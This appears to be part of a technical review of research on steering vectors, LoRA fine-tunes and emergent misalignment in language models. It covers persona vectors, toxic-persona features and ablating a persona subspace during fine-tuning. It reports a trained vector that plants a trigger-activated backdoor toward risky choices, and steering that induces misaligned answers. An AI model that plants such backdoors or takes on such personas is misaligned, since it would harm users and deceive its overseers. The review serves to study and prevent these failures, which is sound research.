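Some behaviours need steering only at certain points in the text. Venhoff and colleagues built a hybrid in which a base model writes the text and a reasoning model determines when to steer it. They first grouped the reasoning model's sentences by type, using a sparse autoencoder with few features. For each type, they trained a vector in the base model that made the reasoning model's sentence more likely and the base model's continuation less likely. They also trained one general vector on randomly chosen reasoning text.

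As the base model generates text, the reasoning model processes the same text, and its activations indicate which type of sentence should come next. The hybrid adds the matching vector at several strengths and keeps the version whose next token the reasoning model assigns the highest probability. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems and the share of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid closed.

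| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1 distilled | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1 distilled | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1 distilled | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1 distilled | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91% |

QwQ-32B learned through reinforcement learning, while the distilled models learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has. Closing 91% of the gap is striking because the hybrid steered only 12% of tokens, but it is the best of five results. Ward and colleagues could not make the base model in the Llama pair backtrack. Trained vectors hardly helped that model on these problems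 either, though they closed 56% of the gap on the easier GSM8K.

Venhoff and colleagues tested which components of the QwQ hybrid mattered. With only the general vector, the hybrid scored 76.8%, so that vector accounted for 13.4 of the 21 points gained. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones gave 77.2%, and using trained vectors of randomly chosen types gave 77.8%. The claim that models learn *when* to reason therefore rests mostly on roughly the last seven points, in one pair of models. The random vectors had length 1, so they may have been much weaker than the trained ones.

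The hybrid also relies on the reasoning model, which selects the vector and picks among the candidate tokens at each steered token. Some of the reasoning model's skill could enter through those choices. One could measure this by letting the reasoning model choose among samples from the unsteered base model.

### Fine-tunes that amount to a constant vector

A trained vector shows what adding the same vector for every input can do. Ordinary fine-tuning may work differently, because the vector it adds depends on the input. If a weight matrix $W$ receives the input $z$, the reference model computes $Wz$ and the updated model computes $(W + \Delta W)z$, so training adds $\Delta W z$.

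Suppose $\Delta W = b a^\top$, the simplest LoRA update, which adds the vector $b$ multiplied by the number $a \cdot z$. Let $z$ be $(10, 1)$ on target inputs and $(10, -1)$ on control inputs.

| $a$ | Added on target inputs | Added on control inputs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | $10b$ | $10b$ |
| (0, 1) | $b$ | $-b$ |
| (0.1, 1) | $2b$ | 0 |

With $a = (1, 0)$, the fine-tune is a steering vector. With $a = (0, 1)$, it averages to zero over the two sets, and no constant vector at this point can replace it. With $a = (0.1, 1)$, it steers only the target inputs. If training changed only this matrix, the difference-in-differences at its output is

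$$D = \Delta W\,\big[\bar z(T) - \bar z(C)\big].$$

The bracket is the reference model's contrast between target and control inputs, so $D$ is zero unless the reference model already represents them differently on average at this point. Even if the direction $b$ is completely new, it is activated by a distinction already present in the reference model. When training changes many layers, later matrices also receive altered inputs and can use new distinctions. The first matrix that training changes can use only the existing ones, though these may be as basic as which word the text contains.

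Wang, Engels and colleagues found fine-tunes close to the first row of the table. For example, they trained Gemma 3 12B to choose risky options, and it then also described itself as risk-taking. They put a LoRA adapter on a single layer and recorded the vectors it added at 40 tokens, half of them from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. These vectors nearly all lay along one line. Adding their average as a constant steering vector reproduced part of the effect. Vectors trained from scratch matched or beat the adapter on all tasks except those with a backdoor.

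For the backdoor, they trained a vector that made the model choose risky options only when a trigger was present, although they always added it to the last token. It worked on almost all new examples of the same kind. They suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that it picks up information from any trigger in the prompt. In support of this, the trigger lost its effect when they restored the original model's attention queries, which help determine what each token attends to. However, neither the vector nor LoRA taught the model to report that it had a backdoor.

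Gröger and colleagues tested how general this is. They trained LoRA adapters on every matrix of their 18 models, for the nine behaviours and 17 question-answering and classification tasks, and split what each adapter adds into

$$\Delta W z = \Delta W \mu + \Delta W (z - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $z$ over many inputs. The first term is constant and the second varies with the input. They then ran the models with only one of the two terms and measured how much of the adapter's gain remained.

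| | Constant part only | Constant part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary maps | 74% | 26% |

The constant part alone produces most of the gain. On the 17 tasks, however, the varying part alone also produces much of it, and removing the constant part in two other ways left 75% and 84% of the gain. The adapters evidently contain two partly redundant solutions for these tasks, so these results do not support describing such a fine-tune as essentially a steering vector.

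Near-parallel additions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because if all activations share a large average $\mu$, then $\Delta W z$ points roughly the same way on every input whatever $\Delta W$ is. Gröger and colleagues checked this with adapters whose weights were random. On the 17 tasks, the changes these adapters made to activations had an average cosine of 0.84 with their own mean, compared with 0.91 for trained adapters. Training mainly contributes the direction of that mean. The trained adapters' mean had a cosine of 0.64 with separately trained constant vectors, while the random adapters' mean had a cosine of only 0.06. LoRA and the constant vectors therefore push the model in related but clearly different directions.

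A constant vector shifts activations on target and control inputs equally at the layer where it is added, so it affects $v_1$ and $D$ only at later layers, once the network has responded to it differently on the two kinds of input. A researcher who computes $D$ at a single layer could therefore miss the vector itself and find only its later effects.

### Steering with the weight change itself

Contrastive weight steering skips activations altogether. A researcher trains one copy of the reference model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, for example on flattering and on blunt answers to the same questions. With weights $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$, the steering direction is

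$$w = \theta_+ - \theta_- = \Delta\theta_+ - \Delta\theta_-.$$

The reference model's weights cancel, and so does whatever both copies learned, such as the topic of the questions. The researcher adds a multiple of $w$ to the weights of the reference model or of a model fine-tuned from it. The effect at each matrix is still a product with $z$, so it varies with the input, unlike the effect of adding a constant vector. The direction $w$ describes how training would move the weights towards the trait. The researcher still has to examine the reference model's activations to learn whether it already represented the trait.

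Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn a weight change into an activation vector. Let $h(x, s)$ be the activation when the model uses the weights $W + s\,\Delta W$, so that $s = 0$ is the reference model and $s = 1$ the fine-tuned one. For small $s$,

$$h(x, s) \approx h(x, 0) + s\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}(x, 0).$$

The derivative depends on $x$, so they average it over $M$ prompts to get one vector,

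$$v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\partial h}{\partial s}(x_m, 0).$$

For the output of a single matrix, the derivative is $\Delta W z$, and $v$ is $\Delta W \mu$, the constant part that Gröger and colleagues isolate. Unlike $v_1$, $v$ does not contain the reference model's contrast $v_0$. It still depends on the reference model's activations because the derivative is taken at $s = 0$.

The approximation introduces two errors, and Kunda and colleagues bound both. The error from treating the change as linear is at most

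$$\frac{s^2}{2} \sum_i \sup_{0 \le s^* \le s} \left|\frac{\partial^2 h_i}{\partial s^2}(x, s^*)\right|,$$

so it is small if the activation responds to the weight change along a nearly straight line. The mean squared error from using one vector for all inputs is at most $L^2Q^2/2$, where $L$ is the largest distance between any two of the sampled inputs, and $Q$ is the largest rate at which the derivative changes with the input.

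The linear approximation can fail when training switches on an inactive unit. Suppose the unit outputs $\max(0, -1 + 2s)$. At $s = 0$ its output and derivative are both zero, so first-order steering predicts no change, but in the fine-tuned model, at $s = 1$, it outputs 1. The bound assumes a smooth function, and a smoothed version of this unit has a large second derivative near $s = 1/2$, where the unit switches on. First-order steering is therefore most likely to miss the parts of a network that were inactive before training.

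The researchers trained adapters for three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) in three models and tested the styles alone and in combination. First-order vectors produced the intended style 42.6% of the time, compared with 27.4% for differences of means and 78.2% for the weight changes. An extra training stage that penalises curvature raised the first-order vectors' score to 46.4%, with most of the gain coming from one model. Approximation error explains only part of the gap between the vectors and the weight changes, because the vectors acted at one layer and the weight changes at all of them. The gap was widest for analogies, where the vectors scored 20% and the weight changes 74%.

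### Where a constant vector falls short

Based on the results with constant vectors, both Sinii and colleagues and Gröger and colleagues argue that adaptation mostly brings out abilities the model already has. The best test of this claim uses a model that lacks the ability. Gröger and colleagues found one among the pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the model could be trained with LoRA to answer in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, but constant vectors worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well. At the early checkpoint, LoRA must therefore have supplied something that a constant vector could not bring out.

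The same checkpoints help show when abilities appear during training. Constant vectors already raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86% at the checkpoint trained on 9 billion tokens. On science questions, neither they nor LoRA did better than always giving the most frequent answer until the checkpoint at 105 billion tokens.

Constant vectors also fall short when they imitate supervised training on new material. Meral and colleagues tried to reproduce fine-tunes that had taught an image generator the faces of six fictional people. Constant vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and LoRA adapters of the same size recovered more. Cai and colleagues found that constant vectors worked much less well, and sometimes failed completely, when the model they imitated had not been trained by reinforcement learning. As the predictions of the starting model and the imitated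 model moved further apart, training all weights did best, followed by LoRA and then the vectors.

Some of these failures have a simple structural cause. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that outputs $x + F(x)$, where a weight change can alter $F$ without changing $x$. Suppose $F(x)$ is $x$ for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so that the inputs −1 and 1 give −1 and 2. Tripling $F$ changes the outputs to −1 and 4, which are 5 apart. Adding a constant after the original layer can't reproduce this, because it moves both outputs by the same amount and leaves them 3 apart. The paper's steering method comes within 1% of full fine-tuning on average, but what it adds depends on the activation, so this result is not evidence about constant vectors. Braun likewise suggests that a constant may be too simple an approximation, which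 could explain why steering fails on many individual prompts.

However, a constant vector can fail even if training added no new direction. Cai and colleagues found that constant vectors worked poorly near the output, where few layers remain to turn the same push into different effects. When they kept a single direction per layer but let the strength of the push vary with each token, performance improved at all four late layers they tested. A constant push of the same size did not reproduce the improvement. The constant vectors lacked a rule for when to push and how hard, and training could learn such a rule for a direction that the reference model already had.

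## Directions fixed before fine-tuning begins: the case of emergent misalignment

A researcher can extract a direction $v_0$ from the reference model and save it before fine-tuning starts. This direction cannot contain any part of $D$, because the training that produces $D$ has not happened yet. Removing $v_0$ during fine-tuning tests whether training depends on it, and adding it to the reference model tests whether $v_0$ can produce the behaviour without training.

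The most thorough use of this design concerns emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Because such narrow training changes the model's behavior so broadly, many researchers suspect it activates something the model already had, such as a representation of a reckless or malicious character.

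### A direction taken from a misaligned model

In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for this representation in models that were already misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on several sets of bad advice and computed a misalignment direction from each resulting model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes this direction as a difference of means over the misaligned model's activations, while *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes it as a contrast between the misaligned model and its starting point. Either way, the direction depends on activations from after training, so it may include a part that training added.

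The directions from different fine-tunes had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Ablating one of them at every layer cut a model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Soligo and colleagues also steered the original Qwen model with such a direction, which tests whether that model could already respond to it. As Nadaf points out, their idea that the direction already mattered in the original model was a hypothesis.

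The similarity between fine-tunes depends on the training data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and insecure code. The average cosine was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. Ablating the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. These differences suggest that the fine-tunes did not all simply strengthen one existing direction. They may have used different existing directions, or each may have added something of its own.

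### Vectors and features from the starting model

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. They compute each vector from the model before fine-tuning. They run the model with a system prompt meant to elicit a trait, such as being evil, and again with one meant to elicit the opposite, then take the difference between the average activations. Because the vector is fixed in advance, they could measure how far fine-tuning moved the activations along it, and they found that this shift predicted how strongly the fine-tuned model showed the trait.

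The same vector can screen training data. For a prompt $x$ with training answer $y$, the score is

$$s(x, y) = v_0 \cdot \big[\bar h_0(x, y) - \bar h_0(x, y')\big],$$

where $y'$ is the answer the model would have given anyway. A high score means that the training answer lies further along the trait direction than the model's own answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested this score and several alternatives by filtering four datasets and retraining on what was left. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the retrained models less evil, according to a judge model, and training on only those examples made them more so.

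However, a good prediction does not show that training works through $v_0$, because harmful answers will score high on a harmfulness direction regardless of how the model learns from them. Measuring shifts along a fixed vector also misses changes perpendicular to it.

OpenAI's persona features come from a sparse autoencoder instead of a pair of prompts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained the autoencoder, which has 2.1 million features, on GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, ranked the features by how much their activity had increased, and steered with the top-ranked ones. Adding the most effective one, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In pretraining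 text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025).

The researchers chose the feature after fine-tuning, by comparing the two models, but its vector comes from a dictionary that existed before fine-tuning, so the feature can still be called old. The method is limited because a dictionary trained only on the base model has no entry for a direction that fine-tuning creates. Such a direction would end up in the reconstruction error or spread over several old features. The method can show that old features became more active, but it is poorly suited to finding new ones.

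Besides the toxic persona, emergent misalignment involves other features that existed before fine-tuning. Some become less active in misaligned models, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that using steering to increase the activity of several of these also re-aligns the models.

### One text with two descriptions of its author

Nadaf started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and extracted a subspace before any of the fine-tuning. The model first answered a question under a neutral system prompt. It then processed that answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as carefully cautious. For each pair, the extracted vector is

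$$\delta = \bar h_0(p^+, x, y) - \bar h_0(p^-, x, y),$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the two system prompts and the average runs over the tokens of the answer $y$. The answer is identical both times, so $\delta$ reflects only what the model has been told about the writer.

Nadaf did this with 12 questions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. The four main directions of the resulting differences form the persona subspace for that domain. If the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such subspaces, their overlap is

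$$\frac{1}{4}\lVert U_a^\top U_b \rVert_F^2,$$

the same average squared cosine as in the comparison of supervised fine-tuning with DPO, where 1 means identical subspaces. For comparison, Nadaf built subspaces from contrasts in style, such as formal against casual, and in topic. The last column below compares larger, eight-dimensional subspaces that pool all four domains.

| Contrast | Overlap between domains | Overlap with the persona subspace |
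|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | – |
| Style | 0.801 | 0.182 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 0.097 |
| Random subspaces | 0.00078 | 0.0016 |

The persona subspaces overlap 657 times as much as random ones, but the topic subspaces also overlap more than 500 times as much, so random subspaces are a weak baseline. The persona prompts also share one sentence in which only the description of the writer changes, and this shared wording could account for part of the overlap. The last column is more informative. It shows that about 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace, so the persona subspace represents more than a way of writing.

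### Removing the subspace and adding it

For the interventions, Nadaf used a version of the persona subspace with up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, saved before training. While fine-tuning the model on bad financial advice, Nadaf replaced every activation $h$ at these layers with

$$h - QQ^\top h,$$

where the columns of $Q$ span the subspace. This is ablation with several directions at once. Nadaf switched it off before testing the trained models.

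The table also includes ablation in a model that was already misaligned, and a different intervention on the weights. For the weight intervention, Nadaf trained only the matrices that write to the residual stream, and filtered the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights) so that these matrices could not write along the subspace. The last column shows how often the model gave the bad financial advice it had been trained to give.

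| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Learned the narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% | 90% |
| Persona subspace removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0% |
| Random subspace removed during fine-tuning | 27.5% | 89% |
| Finished misaligned model, no intervention | 27.9% | – |
| Persona subspace removed from the finished model | 17.7% | – |
| Random subspace removed from the finished model | 28.2% | – |
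| Only writing matrices trained, gradient unfiltered | 26.7% | 80% |
| Same, gradient kept out of the subspace | 26.6% | 82% |
| Same, gradient kept inside the subspace | 11.5% | 51% |

Misalignment dropped to zero in all three training runs. It also did so with a second dataset, which contained dangerous sports advice, and stayed at 0.02% after a second pass through the data.

Nadaf also added the subspace's leading direction to the activations of the original model, which had not been fine-tuned. As the added vector grew from 10% to 30% of the typical activation length, misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 45.4%, more than fine-tuning produced. At least 98% of the answers stayed coherent over this range. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers. At 50%, most answers became incoherent.

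The gradient result is less surprising because activations can still move along the subspace when a matrix is kept from writing along it. Training can make one layer write in a different direction, and the next layer's frozen weights can turn that output into movement along the subspace. Searching the weight changes for a direction that existed before fine-tuning could therefore miss that training had used it.

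### Adding, subtracting and removing during training

Steering during training can have the opposite of the expected effect. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while steering them away from a misalignment direction. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50% in the 7B model and from about 19% to about 28% in the 32B model, across three training seeds at each size. Steering with random vectors did not raise them. Chen, Arditi and colleagues had instead added the unwanted vector during training and removed it afterwards, and found that this helped prevent the model from acquiring the trait.

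An example with a single coordinate shows how both results, and Nadaf's, can follow from training that uses an existing direction. The coordinate measures how far an activation points towards recklessness. In this example, its value is −1 in the reference model, and the model predicts the training data best when later layers receive a value of 2.

| Intervention during training | Coordinate afterwards, with the intervention off |
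|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Add 3 | −1 |
| Subtract 3 | 5 |
| Remove the coordinate | −1 |

If the researcher adds 3 to the coordinate, later layers already receive the target value of 2, so there is nothing to learn. If the researcher subtracts 3, training has to raise the coordinate to 5. If the researcher removes the coordinate, later layers receive 0 whatever its value is, so training has no reason to change it.

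Real training can also use other directions. When Chen, Arditi and colleagues penalised changes along a trait direction, the model learned the trait along different ones. A model trained without the persona subspace could likewise learn to give reckless advice along other directions. Restoring the subspace could then hide what the model has learned, because the subspace's usual value favours cautious advice.

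Nadaf's result is compatible with this, because the model also no longer gave bad financial advice. Either it learned almost nothing from its training data, or it learned something that works only while the subspace is missing. Testing the model with the subspace still removed would distinguish the two, but Nadaf tested it only with the subspace restored.

Nadaf also raises the possibility that the intervention removes the ability to play any bad character. Giving reckless financial advice may be part of the broader misaligned character, in which case no intervention on the subspace could remove one and keep the other. A model trained on harmless data did keep its task under the same intervention, but this is weak evidence because the test measures how aligned the answers are, and a harmless model would pass anyway.

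The random control has a weakness too. It removes as many dimensions as the persona subspace, but the model's activations vary much less along random dimensions than along ones it uses. A better control would remove an unrelated subspace that the model uses just as heavily. The persona subspace also overlaps (average cosine 0.565) with a direction that separates the model's default assistant character from other characters. In a related check, Nadaf excluded that direction from the subspace, and removing the rest still brought misalignment to 0.0%.

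### Before this fine-tuning, or before all post-training

The subspace existed before the fine-tuning on bad advice, but it may date from earlier post-training instead of pretraining. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned, and the subspace overlaps with the assistant direction. Nadaf considers repeating the extraction on the base model the most valuable measurement still missing.

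Related work suggests that at least part of the direction has an earlier origin. Drake and Eberstadt built a persona vector in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, using the method of Chen, Arditi and colleagues, and added it to the base model. The base model gave more misaligned answers than it did with a random vector of the same length, so it could already respond to the persona vector. Nadaf also cites Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who extracted persona vectors from early pretraining checkpoints of another model. Those vectors steered the finished model, although their cosine similarity to the finished model's own vectors was only about 0.3. The direction may therefore have formed early and changed a great deal since.

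### What the first training step can show

Nadaf also argues that fine-tuning makes use of the persona structure from its very first step. To test this, Nadaf compared the log-probabilities of a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same question and defined the margin as

$$\mathcal{M} = \log p(\text{misaligned answer}) - \log p(\text{aligned answer}).$$

How closely does the first step of training on a dataset align with the direction in weight space that raises this margin fastest?

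| Source of the weight change | Cosine with the direction that raises the margin |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, answers shuffled among the requests | 0.0317 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Insecure code as course material | 0.0179 |
| Complete fine-tuning on bad advice (three models) | 0.0028–0.0037 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

Training on insecure code moves the margin more than training on the same code in an educational setting. The difference is small and appears in 69% of the groups of test questions. But harmless chat moves the margin more than insecure code does, so a large effect on the margin is not a sign of bad training data. Complete fine-tuning runs that made the model broadly misaligned point less towards a higher margin than a first training step on harmless chat does.

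The difference between insecure and educational code also did not carry over to the model's behaviour. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on educational code gave 4.5% to 8.0%. The calculation uses only the weights and the probabilities of answers, not the persona subspace, so even a clear result would not have shown that the first step acts through that subspace.

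A simpler measurement in the reference model predicts more. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured how far each test prompt's activation was from the average activation over a training set's prompts. The closer a prompt was to that average, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers to it were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer, which both make the correlation look stronger. Still, the untrained models showed almost no such pattern. The reference model's representations evidently help determine where misalignment will spread, though the distance does not identify which directions are responsible.

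### Steering with persona features and training on their documents

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeats OpenAI's approach on four open models, using existing dictionaries. It compares each misaligned model with a copy trained on *good* advice in the same field, rather than with the model before training. This should remove most of the effect of the topic.

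From the lists of features that differed most, 126 were picked because their descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and 25 of these induced it when added to aligned models. The strongest, a feature for requests to act as a harmful assistant, made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features drawn at random from the same lists had almost no effect.

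Two findings make it harder to conclude that fine-tuning works through these features. How much a feature changed during training did not predict how well it steered the model. In Qwen and Gemma 2, steering with the features that best induced misalignment also did not reliably remove it from fine-tuned models. A feature can therefore induce misalignment through steering without being the cause of misalignment in a particular fine-tuned model.

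To find the kind of text such features might come from, Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that activated each effective feature most. They found villains from fiction, stories of domination and cynical commentary. Fine-tuning the models on a feature's top 1,000 documents made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases.

Yet training on the human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. Even after a language model had cleaned them up and added matching user prompts, the strongest result was 4.6% misaligned answers in Gemma 3, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, training on these produced 10.4% misaligned answers, with under 10% incoherent. Training on questions and answers inspired by random documents produced 4.0% misaligned answers, so the content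 of the documents matters as well as the form.

Wang and colleagues similarly found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that web text does this poorly because it is not written as an assistant's answer. If so, fine-tuning would change how the model uses a direction it already had. The documents that activate these features do not establish where the features came from. The models' pretraining data is not public, and a document that activates a feature may not have helped create it. Testing whether it did would require adding or removing such documents during pretraining.

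### Using an old direction and adding a new one

Nadaf's experiment is good evidence that, in this model, fine-tuning on bad advice normally uses a subspace that already existed. The fine-tuning could also have created something new. For a single direction, $v_1 = (1 + \alpha)v_0 + D_\perp$, and intervening on $v_0$ does not measure $D_\perp$.

Removing the subspace from a misaligned model after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of its misaligned answers. The rest may depend on directions that training added, on other directions that were already there, or on later layers that respond differently. Nadaf notes that the intervention may also be weaker when applied after fine-tuning. Extracting the subspace again from the fine-tuned model, with the same questions and system prompts, would show how far it had moved. Ablating the old and new parts separately would then show which the model relies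 on.

Drake and Eberstadt come close to that comparison in Qwen2.5-32B. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, ablating the misalignment direction extracted from that model cut misaligned answers from about 21% to about 10%, while ablating a persona vector built before fine-tuning did not reduce them. This may mean that the fine-tuned model relies on something the persona vector lacks, but the test is weak. The persona vector worked best at the last layer, where little computation remains for an ablation to affect. Its cosine similarity with misalignment directions from insecure-code models was 0.35 to 0.55. If it is about as close to the medical model's direction, ablating it would leave 70% to 88% of that direction's squared length in place.

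Whether training uses an existing direction also depends on the training method. On the same insecure code, LoRA produced 3.4% misaligned answers in the instruction-tuned model and full fine-tuning produced 0.3%, over four seeds. Both methods had the same reference model and persona direction. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that full fine-tuning is flexible enough to learn insecure coding separately, while LoRA uses the existing persona because that is easier.

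The best hint that fine-tuning adds something new comes from steering the instruction-tuned model before this fine-tuning. Adding the persona vector built in that model made 11.5% of its answers misaligned. A direction from an insecure-code fine-tune, scaled to the same length, produced no misaligned answers out of 800, although it did induce misalignment in the base model. Drake and Eberstadt think this direction may contain components specific to the fine-tune that do not represent misalignment in the original model, but they have not tested this.
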